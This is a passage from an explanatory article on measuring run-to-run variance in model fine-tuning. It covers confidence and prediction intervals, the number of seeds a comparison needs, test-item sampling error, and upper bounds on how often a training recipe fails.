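These ratios apply to single answers on ordinary test examples, and pre-training may matter more for particular skills. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia language models with ten pre-training seeds per size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did, and others learned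 it at very different points in training. Small models from different pre-training runs might therefore differ in whether they have a skill needed for a generalization split, and repeatedly fine-tuning a single published model could not reveal this.

### Why the spread depends on the split

A recipe can give nearly the same score every time on familiar data but very different scores on a generalization split. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI validation set, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels.

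They then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. A model that does this will wrongly accept that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

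Unfamiliar data don't always make scores vary this much between runs. The models were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, and on some kinds of sentence they were consistently wrong. On passives, such as "the student was stopped by the doctor", accuracy was never above 4%. Scores varied widely only where some runs had learned part of the right rule and others had not.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training data allow many solutions with an equally low loss, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It reports that the 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that relies mostly on the words. The groups lie in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights, but scores on a validation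 set drawn from MNLI don't distinguish them.

The way researchers build a test set also affects the spread. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, write the variance of accuracy over N examples as

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [Σ Var(C_i) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)],

where C_i is 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 otherwise. The first sum measures how unstable the single answers are. The second measures how far they change together.

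If half of all runs get each of 1,000 questions right, and the answers vary independently, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across runs. If the questions instead come from ten templates, and each run gets all 100 questions from a template right or all of them wrong, the standard deviation is 15.8 points. The spread is larger because the benchmark in effect has only ten independent questions, even though each question is as hard and as unstable as before.

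Over ten BERT runs, the standard deviation was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on a test of reasoning about numbers. If each answer had varied independently of the others, these figures would have been 0.18, 0.10 and 0.33, so almost all the extra spread on HANS and the number test came from answers that changed together. Both of these sets contain examples generated from rules or templates. A hard test of naturally written sentences had a standard deviation of only 0.40.

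Choosing checkpoints on examples similar to the test data did not reliably reduce the variation between runs. Zhou, Nie and colleagues used 80% of each special test set to pick the checkpoint and tested on the rest. On HANS, this raised mean accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On some other sets, the standard deviation rose.

SCAN, COGS and CFQ are all generated from rules, so they should be prone to the same problem. Most test commands in SCAN's length split share one unfamiliar pattern, so a run's score may depend largely on whether the model generalizes to it.

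### Scores with two peaks

When runs either learn a rule or miss it, their scores form two clusters with little in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 80 seeds for each mix so that they could see the whole distribution of scores.

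With 5% MMLU questions in the training mix, most models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the expected score for guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so with 10%, so a larger share of MMLU questions and a larger model both made runs reach this level more reliably.

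Scoring answers as right or wrong can create artificial clusters, so the researchers also looked at the loss on the MMLU answers. The distribution of that loss had more than one peak too. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so it didn't show that the models had split into two groups.

Scores do not always vary less between runs when the model is larger. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, the correct one for English and a simpler one based on word order, and the test showed which rule a model had learned. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% but some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed.

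They also trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds per model size. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. With only one run per size, a gradual change in the chance of success can look like an ability that appears at a particular size, or like a larger model doing worse than a smaller one.

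## Calculating a confidence interval and the number of runs needed

In the earlier example of five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean. The number 2.78 depends on how many runs there are. Before starting, researchers can work backwards from the interval width they want to the number of runs they need.

### The t interval

If a recipe's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of n independent runs, x̄, is also normally distributed around μ, with standard deviation σ/√n. In 95% of experiments, x̄ falls within 1.96σ/√n of μ, so the interval x̄ ± 1.96σ/√n contains μ in 95% of experiments.

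Researchers rarely know σ, so they use s, the standard deviation of their n scores. The ratio

t = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

varies more than it would with the true σ, because s sometimes comes out much too small and makes the ratio large. Student's t distribution describes how the ratio varies for each number of runs. If the ratio stays between −t* and t* in 95% of experiments, the 95% interval is

x̄ ± t* × s/√n.

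For two runs, t* is 12.71. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as n grows. The second column below gives the half-width of the interval, t*/√n, and the other two columns are for the prediction interval and the true standard deviation, which the next part explains. All three are in multiples of s.

| Runs | Half-width for the mean | Half-width for one further run | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
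|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | 15.56 | 0.45 to 31.9 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.04 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2.14 | 0.76 to 1.46 |

Increasing the number of runs from two to three cuts the confidence interval's half-width by almost three quarters, and increasing it from three to five halves the remaining width. Going from ten runs to twenty cuts it by only about a third.

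*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek benchmark. Their mean is 73.8, and the squared distances from it add up to 38.5. Dividing by two and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The standard error is 4.4/√3, or 2.5 points, and multiplying it by 4.30 gives a half-width of 10.9. The 95% interval for the recipe's mean therefore runs from 62.9 to 84.7. With an interval this wide, a change to the training data would need a very large effect to be detectable.

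### How little five runs reveal about the spread

The interval depends on s, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, it lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of experiments. Solving for σ gives a range from

s × √(4/11.14) = 0.60s to s × √(4/0.484) = 2.87s.

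A reported standard deviation of 2 points from five runs is therefore compatible with a true value from 1.2 to 5.7 points. For the three Greek runs, the range is 2.3 to 27.7 points. When two recipes have five runs each, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so a table showing ± 1.0 for one method and ± 2.5 for another is weak evidence that the first is more stable.

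Someone who plans to run a published recipe once needs a different range, the prediction interval. The new score differs from x̄ because of its own luck and because x̄ is itself uncertain. The two variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n), and the interval is

x̄ ± t* × s × √(1 + 1/n).

After five runs, the prediction interval extends about 3.0 standard deviations on either side of the mean. In the earlier example, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the confidence interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%, but the prediction interval runs from 63.2% to 76.8%. If a colleague repeats the recipe once and gets 65%, that result is consistent with the published mean. More runs would shrink the width of the confidence interval toward zero, but the prediction interval can't get narrower than about 1.96σ on either side.

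### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation s, and each gets n runs. The difference between their means has a standard error of s√(2/n). A test at the 5% level declares a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The power of the test is the probability that it does so when the true gap is d. For 80% power, d has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting

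d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)².

Halving the gap to be detected therefore takes four times as many runs.

In the 2,100 runs described earlier, BERT-large had a standard deviation of 6.9 points on RTE with the standard recipe. With that much spread, detecting a 2-point gap between two methods takes 15.7 × (6.9 / 2)², or about 187 runs per method. On the larger film-review task, the standard deviation was 0.28 points, so detecting a 0.5-point gap takes about five runs per method.

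Five is slightly too low, because it assumes that the researcher knows s. The correction replaces 1.96 and 0.84 with the matching values of the t distribution for 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. Since these depend on n, the researcher has to try successive values of n. The formula gives 6.4 runs with n = 5, 6.06 with n = 6, and 5.8 with n = 7, so seven is the smallest n that satisfies it. Six runs each would give 79.6% power, which is close enough for most purposes. For the RTE example, the correction adds only about one run.

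The number of runs needed also depends on the square of s, so errors in the estimated standard deviation can change it greatly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculates that, with 90% power, its largest effect of 6.3 points would need about 11 seeds per version and a 3.2-point effect about 40. But if the true standard deviation is anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, the 6.3-point effect could need as few as 3 seeds per version or as many as about 400.

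In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) measured how well a small pilot works for planning, using a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers trained with one recipe and different seeds. They aimed to show that two methods are equivalent, meaning that their means differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. When the true means are equal, this takes about 17.1 × (s/margin)² runs per method for 80% power, slightly more than detecting a difference the size of the margin.

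Each pilot used five runs per method, and its standard deviation determined how many new runs to draw for the final test. In one setting, the estimate from the full collection was 12 runs per method, but the typical pilot estimate was nine. The final test succeeded 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Pilots tend to underestimate the standard deviation because a few runs often miss the rare bad seeds. Even ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. Using the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the standard deviation raised the success rate to 80%, but it also raised the typical number of runs to 14.

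A comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Knopov and Shvai re-analysed an earlier study in which two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, had average scores 0.6 points apart. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.2 to +4.3 points, so either method could have been clearly better.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by pairing them, using seed 1 for both methods, then seed 2, and so on. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds and using the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, s_D, to plan the experiment. For 80% power, the number of pairs is about

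7.85 × (s_D/d)².

Pairing runs by seed helps only if a seed that gives one method a high score also tends to give the other a high score. If the two scores in a pair are unrelated, s_D² is 2s², and the formula again gives 15.7 × (s/d)². In the image study, the correlation between the two methods' scores on single test items was about the same for runs with the same seed (0.878) as for runs with different seeds (0.876).

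### Adding the error from the test set

As noted earlier, the luck of which test questions were chosen shifts every run's score together, so more runs can't average it away. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, reports a standard deviation below 0.5 points across three runs on every task measured. It also cautions against using this figure to judge whether two models differ, because it omits the sampling of test items. (These runs repeated only the evaluation, with no new training.)

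To include both kinds of error, let q_i be the share of the n runs that answer item i correctly, and let s_q be the standard deviation of these shares over the m test items. The standard error of the mean score is then about

√(s²/n + s_q²/m).

This slightly overstates the error, because disagreements between runs about single items enter both terms.

The test items can contribute more uncertainty than the runs. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 BERT models, each from a separate pre-training run, on the 872 validation examples of SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. The models had a mean accuracy of 92.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points because all 25 classified the same 82% of the examples correctly. For the mean of five such runs, the standard error is about 0.2 points from the runs and 0.8 points from the test items. With 100 runs, the error from the runs would fall to 0.05 points,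 but the error from the test items would barely change.

Only the first matters for a claim about these 872 reviews. A claim about film reviews in general needs both.

If two methods are tested on the same items, much of the sampling error in the difference between their scores cancels out, because hard items lower both scores. For two models with an accuracy of 70%, tested on separate sets of 277 examples, the difference has a standard error of 3.9 points from sampling. If they share one set of 277 and their correct answers have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 2.1 points. To estimate this standard error from data, the researcher calculates the difference in q_i between the methods for each item and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √m. The researcher still has to add the variances from the runs of each method.

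The result can be misleading without those run variances. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares fine-tuned models, with three seeds each, on chrF++, a score for how closely a text matches a reference. Item-by-item comparisons showed several differences between models, including small ones, while intervals based on the three seeds showed none. An interval based only on items treats the trained models as fixed, so it doesn't cover how scores would vary if someone trained them again. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, where scores varied a lot from run to run, such intervals contained the true difference between two methods only 53% of the time. More runs did not help, because they made the intervals narrower without adding the missing variance.

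### Averages over several splits

CFQ has three MCD splits, and papers usually report their average. The right confidence interval depends on whether the claim concerns these particular splits or all the splits that the same procedure could produce.

Suppose a model has five runs on each of three splits, with means of 40%, 20% and 15% and a standard deviation of 2 points within each split. The average is 25%. If the splits are fixed, only the runs contribute uncertainty, and the standard error of an average over k splits is

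(1/k) × √(Σ s_j²/n),

where s_j is the standard deviation on split j. This gives 0.52 points. The three groups of five runs leave 12 degrees of freedom, so t* is 2.18 and the interval is 25 ± 1.1.

If the splits are treated as a sample of possible splits, each one supplies a single value, its mean. The three means have a standard deviation of 13.2 points. With three values, the half-width is 2.48 times that, so the interval is 25 ± 33. This interval is so wide that it includes negative accuracies, so three splits that differ this much can't show how the model would do on a new one.

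Treating all 15 scores as one sample gives 25 ± 6.3, which is the wrong interval for both claims. This calculation counts differences between splits as differences between runs, and it counts each split five times. A reader who sees a ± beside an average over splits should check which calculation produced it.

It is usually more natural to treat published generalization splits as fixed. The MCD splits, for example, aren't random draws, because a search procedure built them to be as hard as possible. But claims about new combinations in general go beyond these splits, and the narrow interval doesn't support such claims. The scores reported when CFQ was introduced show how much this could matter, since networks that got about a third of the answers right on the first split averaged well under 20% over all three.

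A comparison between two methods is often more precise than an estimate of either method's score, because the difficulty of each split cancels out if it affects both methods about equally. If method A beats method B by 4, 5 and 6 points on the three splits, the differences have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an interval of 5 ± 2.5 even if we treat the splits as a sample.

Random splits are easier to treat as a sample. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) scores one model on six random sets of 200 problems. The model solved 51, 48, 50, 40, 53 and 51 problems, for a mean of 24.4% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The t interval is 24.4% ± 2.4 points. Sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 points, so there is no sign that some sets were unusually hard. The interval applies only to this trained model, because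 it was not retrained between scores.

### t, bootstrap and rank-based methods with 3 to 10 runs

The t interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by treating the observed scores as if they were the whole population. It draws n scores from the n observed ones, with replacement, and takes their mean. After repeating this thousands of times, it reports the range containing the middle 95% of the means.

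With few runs, this range is too narrow. The observed scores vary less around their own mean than around the true mean, so the variance of the resampled means is on average only (n − 1)/n of what it should be. The method also doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated spread, which t* does. With three runs, the lowest resampled mean comes from drawing the lowest score three times, which has a probability of 1 in 27, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. For the three Greek runs it is 68.7 to 76.4, compared with 62.9 to 84.7 for the t interval. A three-run interval of this kind misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time for a symmetric distribution.

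Rank-based methods use only the order of the scores. The simplest interval again runs from the lowest score to the highest. For n runs, it contains the median, the value that half of all runs exceed, with probability 1 − 2/2^n. The median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean, so the three methods can be compared. The table shows how often each interval contains the true value when scores follow a bell curve. The bootstrap figures for five and ten runs are approximate.

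| Runs | t interval | Bootstrap | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 99.8% |

Knopov and Shvai tested a bootstrap that resamples both runs and test items. When variation between runs dominated, its 95% intervals contained the true difference between two methods in 84% of simulations with two runs per method, and in about 94% to 95% with five to eight. When the runs also gave very similar scores to the same items, the figure was still only 90% with five runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarks in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), finds that some comparisons between algorithms need more than 100 seeds.

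Researchers usually compare two methods, A and B, with Welch's t test, which allows the methods to have different standard deviations. It divides the difference between the means by √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n) and compares the result with a t distribution. The main rank-based alternative, the Mann–Whitney test, checks whether one method's runs tend to rank above the other's. With three runs of each method, there are only 20 ways to divide the ranks between them. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so the test cannot be significant at the 5% level. The lowest possible p-value is 2.9% with four runs each and 0.8% with five.

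Any of these methods can give a false alarm. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two equally good reinforcement learning algorithms using five seeds each. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031 and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, so both methods wrongly indicated a difference. At the 5% level, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good algorithms will give a false alarm, and more will if the test's assumptions fail.

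In fine-tuning, scores violate those assumptions most seriously when their distribution has two peaks. Suppose a recipe fails in one run out of five and then scores 53%, while its successful runs average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Its true mean is 66.6%. In a third of all sets of five runs, none fails, and the t interval is then about 70 ± 1.2, well above the true mean. Overall, the 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time with five runs and 89% with ten. When one run fails, the interval is very wide and usually contains the true mean, but no run scores near that mean.

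The bootstrap has the same weakness, because it can't resample a failure that isn't among the observed runs. Rank-based methods don't help either. If the scores form two groups, or if earlier work shows that the recipe sometimes fails, reporting the share of failed runs separately from the mean of the successful ones is more informative. The next section covers the different calculation needed to bound the true failure rate.

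Some benchmarks reduce the influence of extreme runs instead. In *Mars-Bench*, Purohit, Gajera and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20 datasets of Mars images with seven seeds per setting, arguing that three to five may not be enough. They report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging, with bootstrap intervals. But a recipe that fails once in seven runs then gets almost the same result as one that never fails, and many users would care about that difference.

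### Measurements from robot control and image generation

Few studies have measured how confidence intervals narrow as runs are added to fine-tuning experiments, but two have measured this for other kinds of training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to complete tasks without breaking safety rules. They ran eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

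The half-width shrinks by a factor of 1.8 from three to five seeds, close to the 2.0 that the t formula predicts. The percentages themselves don't carry over to accuracy on a language benchmark, because they depend on how much these robots' scores vary. Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five seeds as small, and they used ten for their main results. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the robots occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

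On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three scores happened to be close together and later scores varied much more. A t interval allows for this on average, since t* is large for three runs, but readers can't tell from a single narrow interval that its standard deviation is far too low.

The second study used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard score for image generators. The FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained one model 25 times with different seeds and generated ten sets of images from each copy. The mean FID was 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44 from retraining and 0.14 from generating new images, so retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much. Generating more images from a single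 trained model therefore does not remove most of the uncertainty.

Across model sizes and training lengths, the standard deviation between training runs was typically 1.30% of the FID. From this, Dufour and colleagues derive a 95% half-width of

1.96 × 0.0130 × FID / √N

for N training runs. At an FID of 15, one run has a margin of ±0.38. They recommend 25 runs to reduce it to ±0.1, but their formula gives (0.38/0.1)², or about 15. The larger number does fit the model they use as the example for this FID. That model's own standard deviation was 1.72% of its mean FID of 14.8, and putting these values into the formula gives 25 runs. So 15 is right for the typical spread and 25 for this particular model. Both figures use 1.96, which assumes that the spread is already known. A researcher who has to estimate it from the same runs would need about 17 instead of 15.

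Detecting a gap of 0.1 between two methods takes more runs than estimating one mean to within ±0.1. With 80% power, it takes about 60 runs per method at the typical spread and about 100 at the larger one. The whole study used roughly 100,000 hours of GPU time, so few research groups could run such a comparison for models of this kind.

Dufour and colleagues also measured how the interval depends on what varies between runs. The standard deviation was 0.44 when all seeds varied and 0.29, a third lower, when only the starting weights varied. An interval calculated from runs that change only the starting weights would therefore be too narrow by a third. The standard deviation fell to 0.05 when every seed was fixed and only rounding differences remained. In the low-memory fine-tuning study described earlier, repeating the same seed gave nearly as much variation as changing it, so the importance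 of rounding seems to depend on the kind of training.

### A fine-tuning study with five seeds

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, use t intervals over five seeds. Subliminal learning means that a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write number sequences. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on these sequences with LoRA and asked for its favorite animal. Students often named the teacher's animal more than students trained on ordinary number sequences did.

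Each student answered each of 50 versions of the question 100 times. These 5,000 answers make the rate for one student quite precise, but they don't replace training more students. The interval therefore uses five rates, one per student, with t* = 2.78.

The seed controlled only LoRA's starting weights and the order of the training data. The 50 questions were fixed, and all five students for a given animal learned from the same 10,000 teacher-written sequences. The intervals therefore leave out how much the result would change if the teacher wrote new sequences. If one batch happened to carry an unusually strong trace of the preference, all five students would show it, and the interval could be narrow around a misleading value. To include this variation, the teacher would have to write a new batch for each student.

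A t interval can also be unsuitable for rates, which must lie between 0% and 100%. When a student names its animal in almost none or almost all of its answers, the scores can't follow a symmetric bell curve, and the interval can extend past those limits. The researchers compare traits, tasks and models on a log-odds scale, which avoids the limits but makes differences between very rare answers look large.

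Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested many animals, actors and politicians without correcting for the number of comparisons. If ten independent 95% intervals are each valid, there is still a 40% chance that at least one misses its true value. They therefore warn against treating the interval for any one animal as a separate significance test, and base their conclusions on whether the effect recurs across traits, tasks and models. One of the three models, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect in any of the tests.

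## Estimating how often a run fails

Someone who trains a model once using a published recipe needs to know how likely that run is to fail. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't give that probability.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large 59 times to tell correct answers from hallucinated (made-up) ones. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 fell below 0.70, several of them close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The mean was 0.884. If the 47 good runs averaged 0.97, the 12 failed ones averaged about 0.55, and the 95% interval for the mean is roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That interval is fairly narrow and well above 0.70, yet almost no run scores inside it. More runs would narrow it further, but a reader still couldn't tell from it that one run in five fails. Another recipe in the same experiment had a similar mean, 0.90, and no failures in 59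 runs.

A failed run can also go unnoticed. A hallucination detector that flags nothing looks the same as one that has found nothing to flag.

Whether a run counts as failed depends on a bar τ, chosen before training. The failure rate is then

β = Pr(score < τ).

Mosbach and colleagues count a run as failed if it is no more accurate than always giving the most common label, a threshold that identifies only complete collapse. Choi and colleagues instead set the threshold at the score a user needs.

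### 36 recipes, 59 runs each

The RoBERTa-large recipe was one of 36. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine models, from BERT-base with 110 million weights to Qwen3-14B with almost 15 billion, on training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. They ran each recipe 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. They scored each run on a fixed set of 500 examples by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and on hallucinated answers. A run failed if it scored below 0.70, and a recipe was acceptable if at most one run in ten failed.

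Of the 27 recipes whose mean score reached the 0.70 threshold, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Some of these had a high mean but occasional collapses. Others had a mean just above 0.70, so many of their runs scored just below it.

The researchers compared six rules for approving a recipe. For the last column of the table, they applied each rule to 29 of a recipe's runs and checked the decision against the other 30, using 1,000 random splits per recipe.

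| Approve the recipe if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Of these, over 10% failed runs | Approvals with over 10% failures among the other 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean reaches 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48% |
| median reaches 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48% |
| bootstrap lower limit for the mean reaches 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 46% |
| mean minus two standard deviations reaches 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4% |
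| at most 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 0 | 9% |
| upper bound on the failure rate is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

With 59 runs, counting the failures is enough to remove all 15 bad approvals. The upper bound matters more when there are few runs. After five runs, 19 recipes pass the simple count, but at least seven of them failed in more than 10% of all 59 runs. Subtracting two standard deviations has a similar weakness, because five runs often include no failures, which makes their standard deviation small.

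A more careful recipe would probably give lower failure rates. The BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa runs lasted 120 steps of eight examples each, so the RoBERTa-large recipe processed only 960 examples although 2,000 were available. The runs also used no learning-rate warmup, although Choi and colleagues note that most published recipes that list their settings omit it too. Too few steps and overly large early updates both made BERT fail more often in the earlier studies. The seed also determined which examples each run drew from a larger pool, whereas many studies use the same examples in every run.

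### An upper bound from clean runs

If each run of a recipe fails independently with probability β, the probability that none of N runs fails is (1 − β)^N.

To get an upper bound, choose an error level δ, say 10%, and find the largest failure rate that would still produce N clean runs with probability δ. Solving (1 − β)^N = δ for β gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/N).

If none of five runs fails, the 90% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, U, is 1 − 0.1^(1/5), or about 37%. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. The bound doesn't rely on a normal approximation and holds for any number of runs.

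The same equation gives the number of runs to plan. To show that the failure rate is at most a tolerance ε, U has to be no larger than ε, which requires

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

If the tolerance and the error level are both 10%, the right side is 21.85, so a recipe needs at least 22 runs with no failures. If both are 5%, it needs at least 59, and if both are 1%, at least 459.

| Clean runs | Upper bound, 90% confidence | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Chance that a recipe failing one time in five looks this clean |
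|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 54% | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 37% | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 21% | 26% | 11% |
| 22 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 4.95% | below 0.001% |

Engineers use the same calculation for equipment tests. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) derives the formula for nuclear weapons and also arrives at 22 clean tests for 90% confidence in 90% reliability. For a stockpile of only 20 weapons, 14 clean tests are enough, because the tested weapons make up most of the stock. This reduction doesn't apply to a fine-tuning recipe, which can be run any number of times. For surgeons, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/N as an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, when there are more than 30 cases and none has failed. For 59 clean runs this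 gives 5.1%, close to the exact 4.95%. At 90% confidence the approximation becomes 2.3/N.

If k of the N runs fail, U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures have probability δ:

Σ C(N, j) U^j (1 − U)^(N−j) = δ, summed over j = 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. At 10% for both settings, one failure raises the minimum number of runs from 22 to 38, two failures raise it to 52, and three to 65.

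Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the same problem for small sets of test questions. They show that the usual normal interval shrinks to zero width when every outcome is the same, so five clean runs would seem to prove that a recipe never fails. They consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice and recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximate formula, or a Bayesian one. Their advice suits an estimate that should be right on average, but approving a recipe needs a limit on wrong approvals. A one-sided Wilson bound drops below 10% after only 15 clean runs, and a recipe that fails one time in ten produces 15 clean runs 21% of the time, about twice the intended error level. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian bound needs 21 clean runs, compared with 22 for Clopper–Pearson.

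### Writing a recipe card

Choi and colleagues propose that whoever trains a model publish a short document, a recipe card, with the failure count and the bound. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, what the seed controls, the evaluation data, the score and the bar.
2. Before any run, fix the tolerance, the error level and the number of runs, and record who chose them.
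3. Run the recipe that many times with fresh seeds. Don't use the evaluation data to select runs or to stop them early.
4. Count the runs below the bar, including any that would normally be thrown away, and calculate U. If U is within the tolerance, the claim is "established". Otherwise it is "not established".
5. Record who accepted these settings for the model's actual use, and what happens if the claim is not established.
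6. Publish the card with the score of every run, so that others can recalculate the result or repeat the procedure on their own data.

Two of their cards cover models trained with the same procedure on 500 examples, with a bar of 0.70 and both settings at 10%.

| | BERT-base | DeBERTa-v3-base |
|---|---|---|
| Runs below the bar | 0 of 59 | 3 of 59 |
| Observed failure share | 0% | 5% |
| Upper bound | 3.8% | 11.0% |
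| Verdict | established | not established |

The DeBERTa recipe may well be acceptable. Even a recipe with a true failure rate of 5% passes with 59 runs only 43% of the time, and the researchers calculate that an 80% chance of passing would take 128 runs. Three failures in 65 runs would have passed, but the publisher can't just add six more runs and hope they are clean, because a publisher who keeps adding runs until the bound is acceptable will approve bad recipes more often than the stated error level allows. The error levels of successive cards add up, so someone who plans for two rounds could give each an error level of 5%. That raises the minimum for the first round from 22 clean runs to 29.

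The verdict also depends on the bar. Of 59 RoBERTa-base runs with 500 examples, none failed at a bar of 0.50, 24 failed at 0.55 and 46 failed at 0.70. The clean BERT-base card includes three runs below 0.90, so at that bar it would have the same count and verdict as the DeBERTa card. Publishing every score lets readers apply their own bar, ideally one they chose before seeing the scores.

### What changed the failure rate

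Many users apply a published training recipe to their own data. To imitate this, Choi and colleagues applied the BERT and RoBERTa recipes for question answering to two related tasks, detecting hallucinations in dialogue and in summaries, running each model 29 times per task. BERT-base, which had never failed before, failed in 20 runs on dialogue and five on summaries. All eight combinations of model and task failed in at least 17% of runs.

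These runs differed in length as well as data, lasting 75 steps instead of 120, and the new tasks may be harder. BERT-base had a median score of 0.68 on dialogue, just below the threshold, so many of its failed runs only narrowly missed it. RoBERTa-large had a median of 0.50 on both tasks, so at least half of its runs did no better than guessing. In either case, relying on the result from the original data would have badly misled a user.

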